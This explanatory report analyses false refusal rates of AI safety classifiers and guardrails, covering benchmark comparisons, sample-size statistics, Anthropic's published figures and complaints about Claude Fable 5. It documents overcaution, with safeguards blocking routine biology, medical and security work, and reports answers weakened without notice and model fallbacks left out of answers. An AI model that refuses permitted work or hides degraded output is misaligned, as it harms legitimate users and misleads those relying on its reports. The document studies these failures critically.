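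The false-refusal rates measured for Llama Guard, a family of openly available classifiers from Meta, depend heavily on the choice of prompts. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) tested one version on five ordinary collections, mostly of maths, coding and general questions. *SelfGrader* (2026) and *HE-Guardrail* (2026) both used OR-Bench and AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions. Zhang and colleagues used two sets of 100 prompts from OR-Bench, one hard and one ordinary. Their rates in the table are derived from the differences they report between harmful and benign prompts.

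| Test | Benign prompts | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| *SingProbe Technical Report* | Five ordinary collections | 0.06% |
| *SelfGrader* | AlpacaEval | 0.37% |
| Zhang and colleagues | OR-Bench, ordinary selection | 1% |
| *HE-Guardrail* | AlpacaEval | 1.37% |
| *HE-Guardrail* | OR-Bench | 2.20% |
| *SelfGrader* | OR-Bench | 5.40% |
| Zhang and colleagues | OR-Bench, hard selection | 10% |

Differences in version and setup explain part of the spread, since the classifier had two different rates even on AlpacaEval. But in all three papers that used both an easier and a harder set, it flagged more of the harder set. The pattern was stronger for WildGuard, which by the same calculation flagged 13 of the 100 ordinary prompts used by Zhang and colleagues and 78 of the 100 hard ones.

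*SelfGrader* also tested Llama Guard after the model had answered, and Llama Guard's false positive rate on OR-Bench fell from 5.4% to 1.0% with one model and 0.2% with another. Apparently, including a harmless answer can make the guard less likely to flag a harmless question that looks suspicious.

### What comparisons of guardrail products found

Companies sell classifiers of this kind as "guardrails", and several groups have compared the classifiers' false positives. These comparisons mostly test one layer at a time, so an operator can use them to choose candidate classifiers but not to predict what the whole stack will refuse.

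Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, compared 33 systems from 17 developers, and none of the three works for a guardrail vendor. Some of the systems were dedicated classifiers, while others were general-purpose language models that the researchers asked to judge whether a text was harmful. For 24 of them, the test included 1,100 harmful prompts and 300 plainly benign ones, with all borderline cases left out. Here are some of the results:

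| System | Harmful prompts caught | Benign prompts flagged | 95% interval for benign flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict setting | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.0–1.3% |
| WildGuard | 92.5% | 0.3% | 0.1–1.9% |
| Lakera Guard | 89.6% | 20.3% | 16.2–25.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 70.4% | 2.0% | 0.9–4.3% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 18.3% | 0.0% | 0.0–1.3% |

Lakera Guard flagged a fifth of the benign prompts but caught fewer harmful ones than Qwen3Guard, so an operator would gain nothing on this test by accepting Lakera Guard's false positives. ShieldGemma flagged no benign prompts because it flagged very few prompts overall.

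But when Waibl and colleagues put benign requests into the unusual formats that attackers use, the median false positive rate was 50.4% for the five dedicated detectors and 14.2% for the general-purpose models. The researchers counted these requests as benign because their content was harmless, but an operator might reasonably want to stop some of them. One detector, PIGuard, flagged 58.5% of these requests but only 0.3% of the benign prompts in two other collections, so either figure alone would be misleading.

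Other comparisons disagree even about which kind of error a product makes more often. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guardrail models on prompts, on models' written reasoning and on final answers. The ShieldGemma models wrongly flagged safe content much more often than they missed unsafe content, the reverse of the result in the table above. Kang and colleagues compared 19 guardrails and found that the guardrails missed harmful content more often than they flagged safe content. An operator who chose a classifier based on only one of these studies could easily be surprised by how it behaves on other traffic.

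Some comparisons come from companies that sell guardrails. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) tested several guardrails, including one from their employer, Enkrypt AI. Their dataset mixes everyday prompts with harmless prompts from sensitive fields, and their main score combines false positives with misses, so it cannot show how often a product blocks routine work.

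Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* also comes from a security vendor, Palo Alto Networks, but it gives plain counts. The researchers compared three unnamed cloud platforms, using the same language model on each and setting every filter to its strictest level. Of 1,000 benign prompts, the platforms' input filters blocked 1, 6 and 131. The researchers finished testing before 10 March 2025, so the products may have changed since.

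The third platform's filter blocked 95 maths questions and 25 requests to review computer code. It caught 114 of 123 harmful prompts, only two more than the second platform's filter, but produced 125 more false positives.

These false positive counts include only blocks by the filters, though Unit 42 reports that the model answered the benign prompts with either helpful content or a refusal. The first platform's filter blocked 0.1% of benign prompts, but users of that platform would also have faced any refusals by the model itself.

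### How many prompts a test needs

A test that finds no false refusals does not prove that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If none of 300 prompts is refused, the refusal rate is probably below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts with no refusals. Waibl and colleagues give an upper limit of 1.3% for none in 300 because their interval allows for error in both directions.

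The required number rises quickly if the test does find refusals:

| False refusals found | Approximate upper bound | Prompts needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10,500 |

An operator should plan to test more than the minimum number of prompts. A stack with a true false refusal rate of 0.05%, half the target of 0.1%, has only a 22% chance of handling 3,000 prompts without a refusal, so a test of that size would usually fail to confirm that the stack meets the target.

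The same bound applies to each group of users separately. If 30 of the 3,000 prompts concern toxicology and the stack refuses none of them, its false refusal rate on toxicology could still be almost 10%.

The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent. Waibl and colleagues gave no interval for the false positive rate on one collection they used because its 836 benign prompts are all variations on a single sentence. Paraphrasing 30 questions 100 times each would produce 3,000 prompts but much less evidence than 3,000 different questions.

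Hard benign sets can be smaller because their refusal rates are higher. If a stack refuses 10% of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, the margin of error is a little under 4 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a new layer that adds many false refusals, but not to choose between two similar layers. Testing both versions of the stack on the same prompts makes the comparison more precise, because the operator can count the prompts whose outcome changed.

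### Logging flags without enforcing them

Even a large test set may not resemble what users will send. In a shadow deployment, the operator runs a new layer on live requests and logs its flags without enforcing them. The existing stack still handles each request, so users notice no difference.

Suppose a new classifier flags 500 of 200,000 live requests, a flag rate of 0.25%. Reviewers read a random sample of 100 flagged requests and judge 90 to be benign. The operator can then estimate that about 450 of the flags are wrong, or 0.225% of the traffic. Even before the review, the flag rate is an upper limit on the share of requests a layer wrongly flags, because wrong flags are included in the total.

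If the new layer scores only the requests that the existing layers let through, this figure is close to the rate that the product formula needs. The operator can then combine it with the existing stack's false refusal rate, even if the layers are correlated.

The method works best for layers that only block. A standing instruction produces no flag to log, because its effect appears only in the model's answer. To test such a layer, the operator must also run each request through the modified stack and compare the two answers, which roughly doubles the computation for those requests. Agent sessions are harder still to test, because the log shows the step at which a new layer would first have stopped the agent, but not whether the agent would have found another way to finish.

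Logging can also replace some removal tests on live traffic. Removing a layer might let a dangerous request through, so the operator can instead leave the layer in place and review the requests that only it flagged. This requires the other layers to keep scoring a request after the first flag, but many stacks stop scoring at that point to save computation. Logging also cannot cover an output classifier if the request never reached the model, since there is no answer to score.

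Someone has to read users' messages to judge whether the flags were right, so the operator needs permission to read them and reviewers who understand the subject. A reviewer without training in biology may mistake a routine laboratory question for a dangerous one and record a false positive as a correct flag. Live traffic also contains few requests from people who gave up after earlier refusals. If toxicologists have stopped using the product, a shadow deployment will find almost no false positives in toxicology. Only a set of hard benign prompts from that field can show whether the safeguards would refuse toxicologists' legitimate requests if they came back.

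## Reading the refusal rates that developers publish

Only the developer can log flags on its own traffic, so everyone else must rely on the rates it publishes. Anthropic's published rates for its safeguards range from 0.03% to 44%. Better classifiers explain some of that range, but the figures also measure different things. To interpret a rate, readers need to know what it is a share of (requests, sessions or users), whether it includes all flags or only wrong ones, which layers it covers, and whether the traffic came from ordinary users or from one field.

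### From 44% to 0.38%

The best-known figure comes from Sharma and colleagues, who tested several versions of their classifiers before publishing in January 2025. Their prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, because they had prioritized robustness to attacks. They then added training data, expanded the list of permitted topics and reset the thresholds. The improved method, still using the prototype's rules on weapons, had a false positive rate of about 1.74%.

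The 0.38% figure comes from a third version, which combined the improved method with a narrower set of rules that covered only chemical weapons. Some of the difference between 44% and 0.38% may therefore come from guarding against fewer things rather than from the improved method.

The strongest evidence of safety also comes from a different version, the prototype. Attackers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it, and none found a technique that reliably extracted detailed answers to all the target questions. The 0.38% version faced only automated attacks, so the study did not show that a system with so few refusals could withstand the same effort. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) similarly cautions that the classifiers the company was about to deploy might be less robust than the ones it had opened to a public challenge, because they were smaller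 and had a lower target for false positives. The report does not state the target.

The 0.38% also corresponds to only 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which Sharma and colleagues drew at random from free and paying users. If the classifiers blocked 19 conversations that the model would have answered, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 0.23% to 0.59%.

Anthropic's announcement of the research added that the increase was not statistically significant, but this does not rule out a real increase. The published error bars treat the refusal rates with and without classifiers as if they came from separate samples. On that basis, 19 extra refusals are within the noise if the model itself refuses more than about 0.8% of conversations. But a classifier can only add refusals to the model's own, so if the researchers scored the same answers with and without the classifiers, the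 classifiers caused all 19 extra refusals. The only uncertainty would then be how common such refusals are in the rest of the traffic.

### Three descriptions of the same number

Sharma and colleagues described the 0.38% as an absolute increase in refusals on production traffic, meaning requests from real users. Anthropic's 2026 post *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes it as an increase in refusals of "harmless queries". Cunningham and colleagues, whose paper the post summarises, call it a refusal rate on production traffic.

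These descriptions are not equivalent. An increase in refusals excludes those the model already made by itself, which a refusal rate would normally include. Describing the extra refusals as refusals of "harmless queries" also assumes that all 19 were mistakes, but the sample came from ordinary traffic, which could have included a few dangerous requests.

The same post compares the 0.38% with the newer system's 0.05% and reports an 87% drop. Cunningham and colleagues also measured a system of the older design on production traffic, where it refused 0.073% of queries. The drop from that rate to 0.05% is about 32%.

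Different denominators may explain part of the difference. The 0.38% is a share of sampled conversations, whereas the newer rates are shares of queries. If the average conversation had five queries, and each blocked conversation had one blocked query, 0.38% of conversations would be 0.076% of queries. That is almost exactly the later figure, but the match could be a coincidence, because the thresholds, the rules and the protected model had also changed.

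A percentage reduction is hard to use without its starting rate. Anthropic later reported cuts of about 85% in biology handovers and 60% in cybersecurity false positives for its Fable models, but biologists and security workers can't work out from those figures alone how many requests will still fail.

### The launch figures for Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that the new safeguards triggered, on average, in less than 5% of sessions. Comparing this figure with the 0.38% is of little use because the two measure very different things.

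Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). Anthropic had set them to catch most biology and chemistry requests, so the figure includes many sessions in which the classifier worked as intended. Most of what it counts is also milder than a refusal, because in Anthropic's apps a flagged request went to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that could still answer it.

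For software developers who used the model through its programming interface, however, a flagged request was blocked by default unless the developer had set up a fallback, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. The same flag could therefore mean a slightly weaker answer for one user and no answer for another, and a single average for all sessions does not show this difference.

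The launch figure also left out the safeguard against requests for help building frontier models, which Anthropic added because it worried about speeding up other companies' work on them. At first, Anthropic used this safeguard to weaken Fable 5's answers without telling the user, for example by modifying the prompt. The original system card, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. These requests did not fall back to another model, so a session with a deliberately weakened answer could still count among the more than 95% that Anthropic described as having no fallback.

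After protests, Anthropic announced within days that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that invisible safeguards can be targeted more narrowly, with "very few false positives", because users cannot probe them. By that reasoning, the visible replacement probably flags more harmless requests. The revised system card gives no rate for the replacement, so the 0.03% should not be applied to it.

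Here are Anthropic's main figures side by side:

| Figure | Share of | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | Claude.ai traffic, prototype | Refusals |
| 1.74% | Claude.ai traffic, same rules as the prototype | Refusals treated as false positives |
| 0.38% | Conversations, chemical weapons rules only | Refusals added by the classifiers |
| 0.05% | Queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Queries the classifiers would have refused |
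| Under 5% | Fable 5 sessions | Sessions with at least one flag from the new classifiers |
| 0.03% | Fable 5 traffic, estimated | Answers weakened without notice |

### Requests, sessions or users

A rate per session is usually higher than a rate per request, because one flag is enough to count the whole session. How much higher depends on how the flags are spread. Suppose every session has 20 requests and 5% of sessions contain a flag. Then 0.25% of requests are flagged if each of those sessions has only one flagged request, and 5% are flagged if the classifier flags every request in them. Anthropic's launch figure could come from either pattern.

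Neither kind of rate shows how many people are affected. If 10,000 users each send 100 requests and 0.05% of the requests are flagged, there are 500 flags. They could fall on 500 different users, who each lose one request, or on ten users, who each lose half of their requests. The second pattern is more likely if the flags depend on the subject of the request.

The estimate for the safeguard on frontier AI development is unusual because it covers the share of customers affected as well as the share of traffic, which was 0.03%. If all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, and those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have altered 30% of their requests. AI companies may well send much more than average. If they accounted for 2% of all traffic, the safeguard would have altered 1.5% of their requests. In either case, had the safeguard been visible,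 they would have noticed it far more often than the 0.03% figure suggests.

The most useful denominator for a refusal rate depends on what the rate will be used to decide. A rate per request suits a chat service where a user can rephrase. For agents, the share of sessions with a flag is better, because one flag can end a long task. An operator who wants to know whether people in a profession can use the product at all needs the share of them who are flagged repeatedly. A developer could publish this by reporting how many users account for half of all flags.

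### Who decides that a flag was wrong

To calculate a false positive rate, someone has to decide which requests were benign, and the developer usually decides by its own rules. At Fable 5's launch, for example, Anthropic could have counted a flag on the nurse's benign question about castor beans as intended, because its rules covered most of biology.

Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report shows how much this choice matters. Its classifiers blocked 64.6% of the questions in WMDP, a test of knowledge related to dangerous weapons, and 72.3% of those in VCT, a test of practical virology. The report counts these blocks as good coverage, though it notes that neither test contains the questions most directly related to the threat, because their creators left out the most hazardous material. It counts blocks on the biology questions in GPQA, the set of very difficult science questions, as false positives.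 A virologist would lose the answer whether the blocked question resembled one in VCT or one in GPQA, but only the GPQA block would raise the published false positive rate.

Test sets described as benign also need checking. Sharma and colleagues took 1,000 chemistry queries from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and described them as benign. The model that selected the queries was told to check only whether a conversation was about chemistry, so some of the refusals on this set may have been correct.

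### The layers and the traffic behind a figure

The WildChat test is still valuable because it measures two layers separately. The model itself refused 3.6% of the chemistry queries and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, so a chemist faced a combined refusal rate of 7%. A published rate for the classifiers alone would have covered less than half of those refusals.

The same caution applies to Fable 5, which kept Anthropic's older classifiers against chemical and biological weapons alongside the new ones. The launch announcement reports how often sessions triggered the new safeguards, but not how often the older classifiers blocked a request or the model itself declined. A reader would need those numbers too, and the overlap among all three safeguards, to calculate a rate for the whole stack.

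The choice of traffic can matter even more. The classifiers that added 0.38 points on general traffic added 3.4 points on the chemistry queries, about nine times as much, and they flagged more than a quarter of GPQA's chemistry questions. A developer could truthfully publish any of these three figures for the same classifiers. Rates can differ even between two samples of general conversation. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds for their older-design system to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and it then refused 0.073% of production queries.

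A published rate can also go out of date quickly. According to the 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic can retrain a classifier on variations of a newly discovered attack in less than an hour, although deployment can take days. In one test, retraining cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53% but raised the false positive rate on GPQA's biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%, probably because the classifier had become more suspicious of biology in general. Anthropic thought that adding harmless examples of advanced biology to the training data could correct this. Until it did so, a biologist relying on the earlier rate would have underestimated the new classifier's false positives by about a sixth.

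### Comparing with OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Comparing companies is even harder. Cunningham and colleagues describe a two-stage biology safeguard at OpenAI, in which a fast classifier checks whether content is about biology and a second one that uses more compute examines what the first flags. They give no refusal rate for it. If OpenAI published a flag rate for the first stage alone, it would mostly measure how many people ask about biology.

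Google DeepMind's separate rates for ordinary coding prompts and harmless look-alikes are more informative than a single average. But they cover only its cyberattack probe and exclude refusals by Gemini itself, so comparing them with Anthropic's figure for sessions doesn't show which company blocks more. A buyer comparing products would do better to send the same benign prompts to each.

### Why most flags on ordinary traffic are wrong

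Developers often publish a flag rate, which includes correct flags, because someone would have to review the flagged requests to calculate a false positive rate. On general traffic, using the flag rate in place of the false positive rate usually does little harm.

Suppose that 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, and that a layer catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest. Out of 10 million requests, 100 are harmful and the layer catches 95 of them. It also flags about 5,000 of the 9,999,900 benign requests. Only 95 of the roughly 5,095 flags, or about 2%, are correct.

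Most of this layer's flags are false, even though it detects 95% of harmful requests and has a false positive rate of only 0.05%. Benign requests outnumber harmful ones by 100,000 to 1, so even that small error rate produces more false flags than there are real attacks. A flag alone is therefore weak evidence against a user. If each flag came from a different person, an operator who suspended everyone flagged by this layer would be wrong about 98% of the time.

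To see how close the two rates are, let h be the share of requests that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. Then:

flag rate = hd + (1 − h)f

share of flags that are right = hd ÷ flag rate

The flag rate exceeds the false positive rate, f, by h(d − f), which is always less than h, the share of requests that are harmful. In the example, the flag rate is 0.051% and the false positive rate is 0.05%, so it hardly matters which one the developer publishes.

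The next table keeps the same layer and changes only how common misuse is:

| Harmful requests | Flag rate | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.051% | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.059% | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.145% | 66% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.0% | 95% |

If about 1 request in 1,900 is harmful, half of the flags are correct. Anthropic describes its 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries. This is a fair approximation if harmful requests are much rarer than 1 in 1,900, which is plausible for misuse involving weapons of mass destruction on a general chat service.

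It is less plausible for computer security, where attackers have more reason to try because they can make money. If 1 request in 100 on a security platform were harmful, the flag rate in the table would be 20 times the false positive rate. An outsider who treated the two as the same would think the layer far less accurate than it is. The false positive rate is also likely to be higher there. If it were 2%, the same layer would flag 2.9% of requests, and about a third of those flags would be correct.

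The approximation also fails when the rules deliberately cover legitimate work. Suppose that 2% of all requests concern biology, that the rules lead the classifier to stop 90% of them, and that it wrongly flags 0.05% of everything else. The overall flag rate is then about 1.85%, and the developer intended 97% of the flags. This rate is nearly 40 times the classifier's error rate on other subjects, but it is far below the 90% chance that a biologist's request in the field will be stopped.

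## Finding out which scientists and security workers are blocked

Suppose that 1% of the benign requests to a service concern biology, and that the stack refuses 30% of those but only 0.05% of the rest. The average false refusal rate is then:

0.01 × 30% + 0.99 × 0.05% ≈ 0.35%

In this stack, biologists send 1% of the requests but receive 86% of the false refusals. The average doesn't show this, because it would be the same if the stack refused 0.35% of requests on every subject.

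The average refusal rate can also fall because these users give up. If four out of five biologists leave, it falls to 0.11%, although the stack still refuses 30% of the remaining biologists' requests. Retraining the classifier to refuse 10% of biology requests instead of 30% would lower the average only to 0.15%, so an operator who tracked only the average would see a larger improvement from biologists leaving than from the retraining.

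*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Vals AI, a company that tests models on economically useful tasks, scored Claude Fable 5 in two ways. The first method let the older Claude Opus 4.8 answer whatever the safeguards stopped, and the second counted every refusal as a failure. Counting refusals as failures barely changed the overall score, which went from 75.14% to 74.92%. But on GPQA Diamond, a selection of very hard science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which took Fable 5 from second place to 94th. The safeguards must have stopped at least 37.6% of these questions, because Opus 4.8 answered that share correctly under the first method.

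### Why wrong flags gather in a few fields

A safeguard has to recognise dangerous work by the words and data in a request. People who treat diseases or defend networks use many of the same words as people who want to spread the diseases or attack the networks.

Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, measured what this meant for patients. They typed 500 questions from a public collection of health searches into Fable 5 during the four days in June 2026 when it was first available. The safeguards handed 243 of them (48.6%) to Opus 4.8 before Fable 5 had written anything, and cut off another 21 answers partway through. The rate depended heavily on the subject:

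| Subject of the question | Questions | Handed to the older model |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 36 | 89% |
| Pregnancy and reproduction | 29 | 79% |
| Infectious disease | 50 | 68% |
| General and other | 223 | 43% |
| Ear, nose, throat and eyes | 33 | 27% |
| Mental and behavioural health | 19 | 26% |

Some of these groups are small, so the table is better evidence that subjects differ than that they rank in this exact order. Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions could still be accurate. If about half of such questions trigger a flag, the session rate can stay below 5% as long as fewer than one session in ten contains such a question.

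Disease vocabulary may have set off the classifier. Of the 30 questions containing the word "cancer", 27 were sent to the older model, as were all ten containing "spread". Only 1 of the 55 questions about diagnosis or treatment, which seldom name a disease, was sent there. But the questions also differed in subject, since some asked how to stop a symptom and others asked about surviving a disease. Adiniaev and colleagues never submitted the same question in two wordings, so they could not separate the effect of the words from that of the subject.

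Every layer in a stack has this problem, so several layers can have their highest false positive rates in the same fields. Their false positives can then affect the same people even if the layers rarely flag the same requests. Suppose each of two layers flags 10% of benign biology requests and 0.02% of other benign requests, biology is 1% of the traffic, and the layers err independently within each field. The correlation between their errors across all traffic is only about 0.08, which looks close to independence. Yet together they refuse 19% of a biologist's benign requests and 0.04% of everyone else's, and 83% of their false refusals affect biologists. An operator can see this only by measuring each layer's false positive rate separately for each field.

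Safeguards from different developers do not always react to the same subjects. Adiniaev and colleagues also put the 500 questions to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which declined 95. If its refusals were unrelated to Fable 5's handovers, Fable 5 would have handed over about 46 of those 95, but it handed over only 25. A veto stack of the two would have stopped 313 of the 500 questions, or 63%, compared with 58% if the layers were independent. However, these were whole products from two companies. Classifiers from one developer often share rules and training data, so they may overlap much more.

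### Biology students and biologists

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, suspended it on 12 June after a US government directive, and restored it on 1 July. The company had deliberately blocked almost all biology at launch, so most of the flags biologists encountered resulted from its policy or safety margin.

A small unsigned test from launch week, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, shows how wide the block was. The tester sent Fable 5 the first 15 questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, the exam-style test mentioned earlier:

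| MMLU subject | Questions blocked, of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school maths | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked questions concerned natural selection among giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, so Fable 5's own safeguards caused the blocks. Fifteen questions is a small sample, but blocking all 15 implies a true block rate above about 80% for questions of that kind. The test's conclusion that the classifier blocked school biology more often than virology is less certain, because a difference of four questions could be chance.

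Journalists got similar results by hand. According to Silicon Canals, The Verge and Business Insider found that Fable 5 handed over questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines and prions.

Some professionals had trouble before they had asked anything about biology. Mike Famulare, who models diseases at an institute of the Gates Foundation, was using Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. He said that the first message of nearly every session on his account went to Opus 4.8, including one that was just "hello!" (Claburn, 2026, *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*).

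Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, summarised Famulare's explanation. Claude Code sends the model a long preamble with every message, which includes the names of any outside tools the user has connected. Famulare had connected several databases, one with "Global Burden of Disease" in its name, and he concluded that the classifier was scoring this preamble. This is one user's inference, and Hyrax gives no confirmation from Anthropic. If he was right, rewording his questions could not have helped, because the names of the tools he needed for his job were sent with every message. Tests that use single questions in an empty chat window would miss such flags, so an operator should also test with the files and tools that people in a field normally have loaded.

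Complaints resumed when the model returned in July. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) collected several from the social network X, including one from an immunologist who had asked for the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research. Users saw a notice that the safeguards were "intentionally broad right now" and could flag safe, routine work.

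After the August retraining, virologists, toxicologists and people who design molecules still get a less capable model. Anthropic's help page for Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, recommends neither model for professional biology research or drug development.

### Tests built from published research

Exam questions and health searches are a poor guide to what a working biologist would experience. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) is a better one because it includes 61 tasks adapted from published studies. In one, the model has to design short proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenoms. The researchers also invented 46 tasks that conceal a hazard. In one of these, the user wants help producing an unnamed protein, and the model can discover that the protein is toxic only by inspecting the attached sequence file.

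They ran every task three times on 16 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that lets a model open files and use tools. The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, but did not include Fable 5. The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the tasks from published research and between 1% and 62% of the concealed hazards. Nearly all of them refused the published research more often than the concealed hazards.

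Most of the refusals came from filters that the providers place around their models. OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the published-research tasks before GPT-5.5 could respond, and the model declined another 4%, or about 7% of those that reached it. When the researchers asked the model only to judge whether each task was safe to accept, the filter still blocked 40% in one of the two harnesses they used with GPT-5.5. A biosecurity officer who wanted a second opinion on a colleague's experiment could therefore be blocked as often as the colleague.

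Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters react to surface wording. They cite the fact that the combinations that refused more published research also refused more concealed hazards (correlation 0.91). That is weak evidence, because any stricter product will refuse more of everything. The higher refusal rate on published research than on concealed hazards supports their explanation better. However, they wrote the concealed hazards to avoid alarming words, which accounts for some of the difference.

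The 7% to 74% range is not a range of false refusal rates, since the researchers say an ideal system might refuse some of the published-research tasks, many of which are dual-use. Some of the researchers work at LatchBio, which makes software for biologists and has an interest in models that answer biologists' questions. The researchers have released only two of the 107 tasks, for security reasons, so outsiders cannot check how many of the refused tasks were benign.

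Other tests suggest a smaller problem for ordinary questions. *BioTIER* (2026) tested 52 models and found that most answered the large majority of benign biology questions. Models differed by more than 90 percentage points in how often they complied with dangerous requests, and the paper concludes that a developer can refuse more dangerous requests without refusing more biology questions in general. The two studies are compatible if long research tasks with attached data contain more that could trigger a filter than short questions do, though neither tested this directly.

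An operator with no biologists to write test prompts could borrow the method of *RefusalBench* (2026). It draws benign prompts from Open Targets, a database of human proteins that drugs might act on, and riskier ones from the pathogen entries in UniProt, a general protein database. *RefusalBench* compares 19 models on these prompts. It objects that developers advertise falling false refusal rates when no shared evidence supports those claims for scientific tasks.

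### Security workers

*Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) collected complaints from people in computer security the day after Fable 5's launch. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM said the model rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post." Matt Suiche, who works at a security startup, said a request for secure code counted as security work and went to the older model. Another researcher had trouble with a code review. Claburn lists a bug report from a user who wanted help editing a résumé for an application security architect job.

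Some of these people also do work that Anthropic blocks on purpose. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* identifies Palmiotti as head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force, so many of her requests probably fall under the dual-use policy. Requests to read a blog post or write software without security holes usually don't. Refusing to write secure code is a particular problem because the safeguard is meant to reduce successful attacks.

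Suiche thought that the filter looked for keywords and that any cybersecurity term would trigger it. The launch-week test counts against this, because Fable 5 answered all 15 computer security questions, although a sample this small is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 18%. Vals AI, however, reported refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. The classifier may react more to code and practical instructions than to textbook knowledge, which would explain the difference. It would also explain Palmiotti's experience, since a security blog post can contain working attack code.

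An operator could test that explanation by sending the stack three versions of the same material: a textbook question about a type of vulnerability, a request to fix that vulnerability in a piece of code, and an article describing a past attack on it. A single rate for "cybersecurity" would combine all three. Google DeepMind's results for ordinary coding prompts and harmless look-alikes show how informative separate rates can be.

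These problems are unlikely to disappear soon for security workers. Anthropic's help page says that Fable 5 and 5.1 can assist with routine security tasks, but that users should expect high fallback rates.

### AI researchers and people who test models

Fable 5's safeguard on frontier AI development, which was invisible at first, affected another group of researchers. It covered work such as preparing data for a large model's initial training and running that training across many computers. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that AI researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage". According to Silicon Canals, Jeremy Howard of Fast AI objected that independent researchers would fall further behind Anthropic's staff, who work without the restriction.

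pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* quotes Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic scientist, who complained that the limits would affect people who develop AI for cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Someone who trains a model on biological data could run into the restriction on AI development and the one on biology in the same project.

These protests are evidence about the policy, but they cannot show whom it affected. While the safeguard was invisible, a researcher who got a poor answer could not tell whether Anthropic had weakened it or the model had done badly, so the company's own estimate was the only figure available. After Anthropic apologised, as Willison reported, and switched to visible handovers, users could begin to count them.

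AI safety researchers probably share some of these problems. A team that trains a large model to study how it learns bad behavior may need the same training code as a team that wants to build a competing model. However, the complaints that Silicon Canals quotes are about AI research in general and don't include a count of blocked safety experiments.

The effects on people who run benchmarks are better documented, because they record every task. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, saw Fable 5 fall back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. Evaluators running Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer-based tasks, reported refusals on about 35% of the tasks.

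Evaluators whose software called Fable 5 directly could count a refusal as a failure or send the task to the older model, Opus 4.8. In Claude Code, Opus 4.8 took over automatically, sometimes in the middle of a task. The program recorded the switch in a separate log entry but not in the answer. Anyone who scored the answers without searching the logs would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work.

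Agents' Last Exam did separate them. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, and the pass rate on tasks that Opus 4.8 took over was 17.6%. The combined rate was 22.0%, which put Fable 5 behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 24.0%. The combined rate implies that Opus 4.8 took over only about 15% of the scored tasks, so the 35% must count something else or cover a different set of tasks.

Mixed results like these also affect safety testing. If the classifier sends most of outside evaluators' questions about dangerous biology to the older model, they will mainly learn what that model can do. They can still test whether the safeguards work, but to measure how much the underlying model could help with dangerous biology, they need access to it without the classifiers.

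### What the complaints can and can't establish

Public complaints cannot be used to estimate the rate of false refusals. Claburn mentions an estimate of 18 to 30 million Claude users. If only one in 10,000 of them complained in public, that would be 1,800 to 3,000 people, enough to fill many news articles. Complaints also come mostly from people for whom something went wrong, and someone with a large following on X is more likely than a nurse to reach a journalist.

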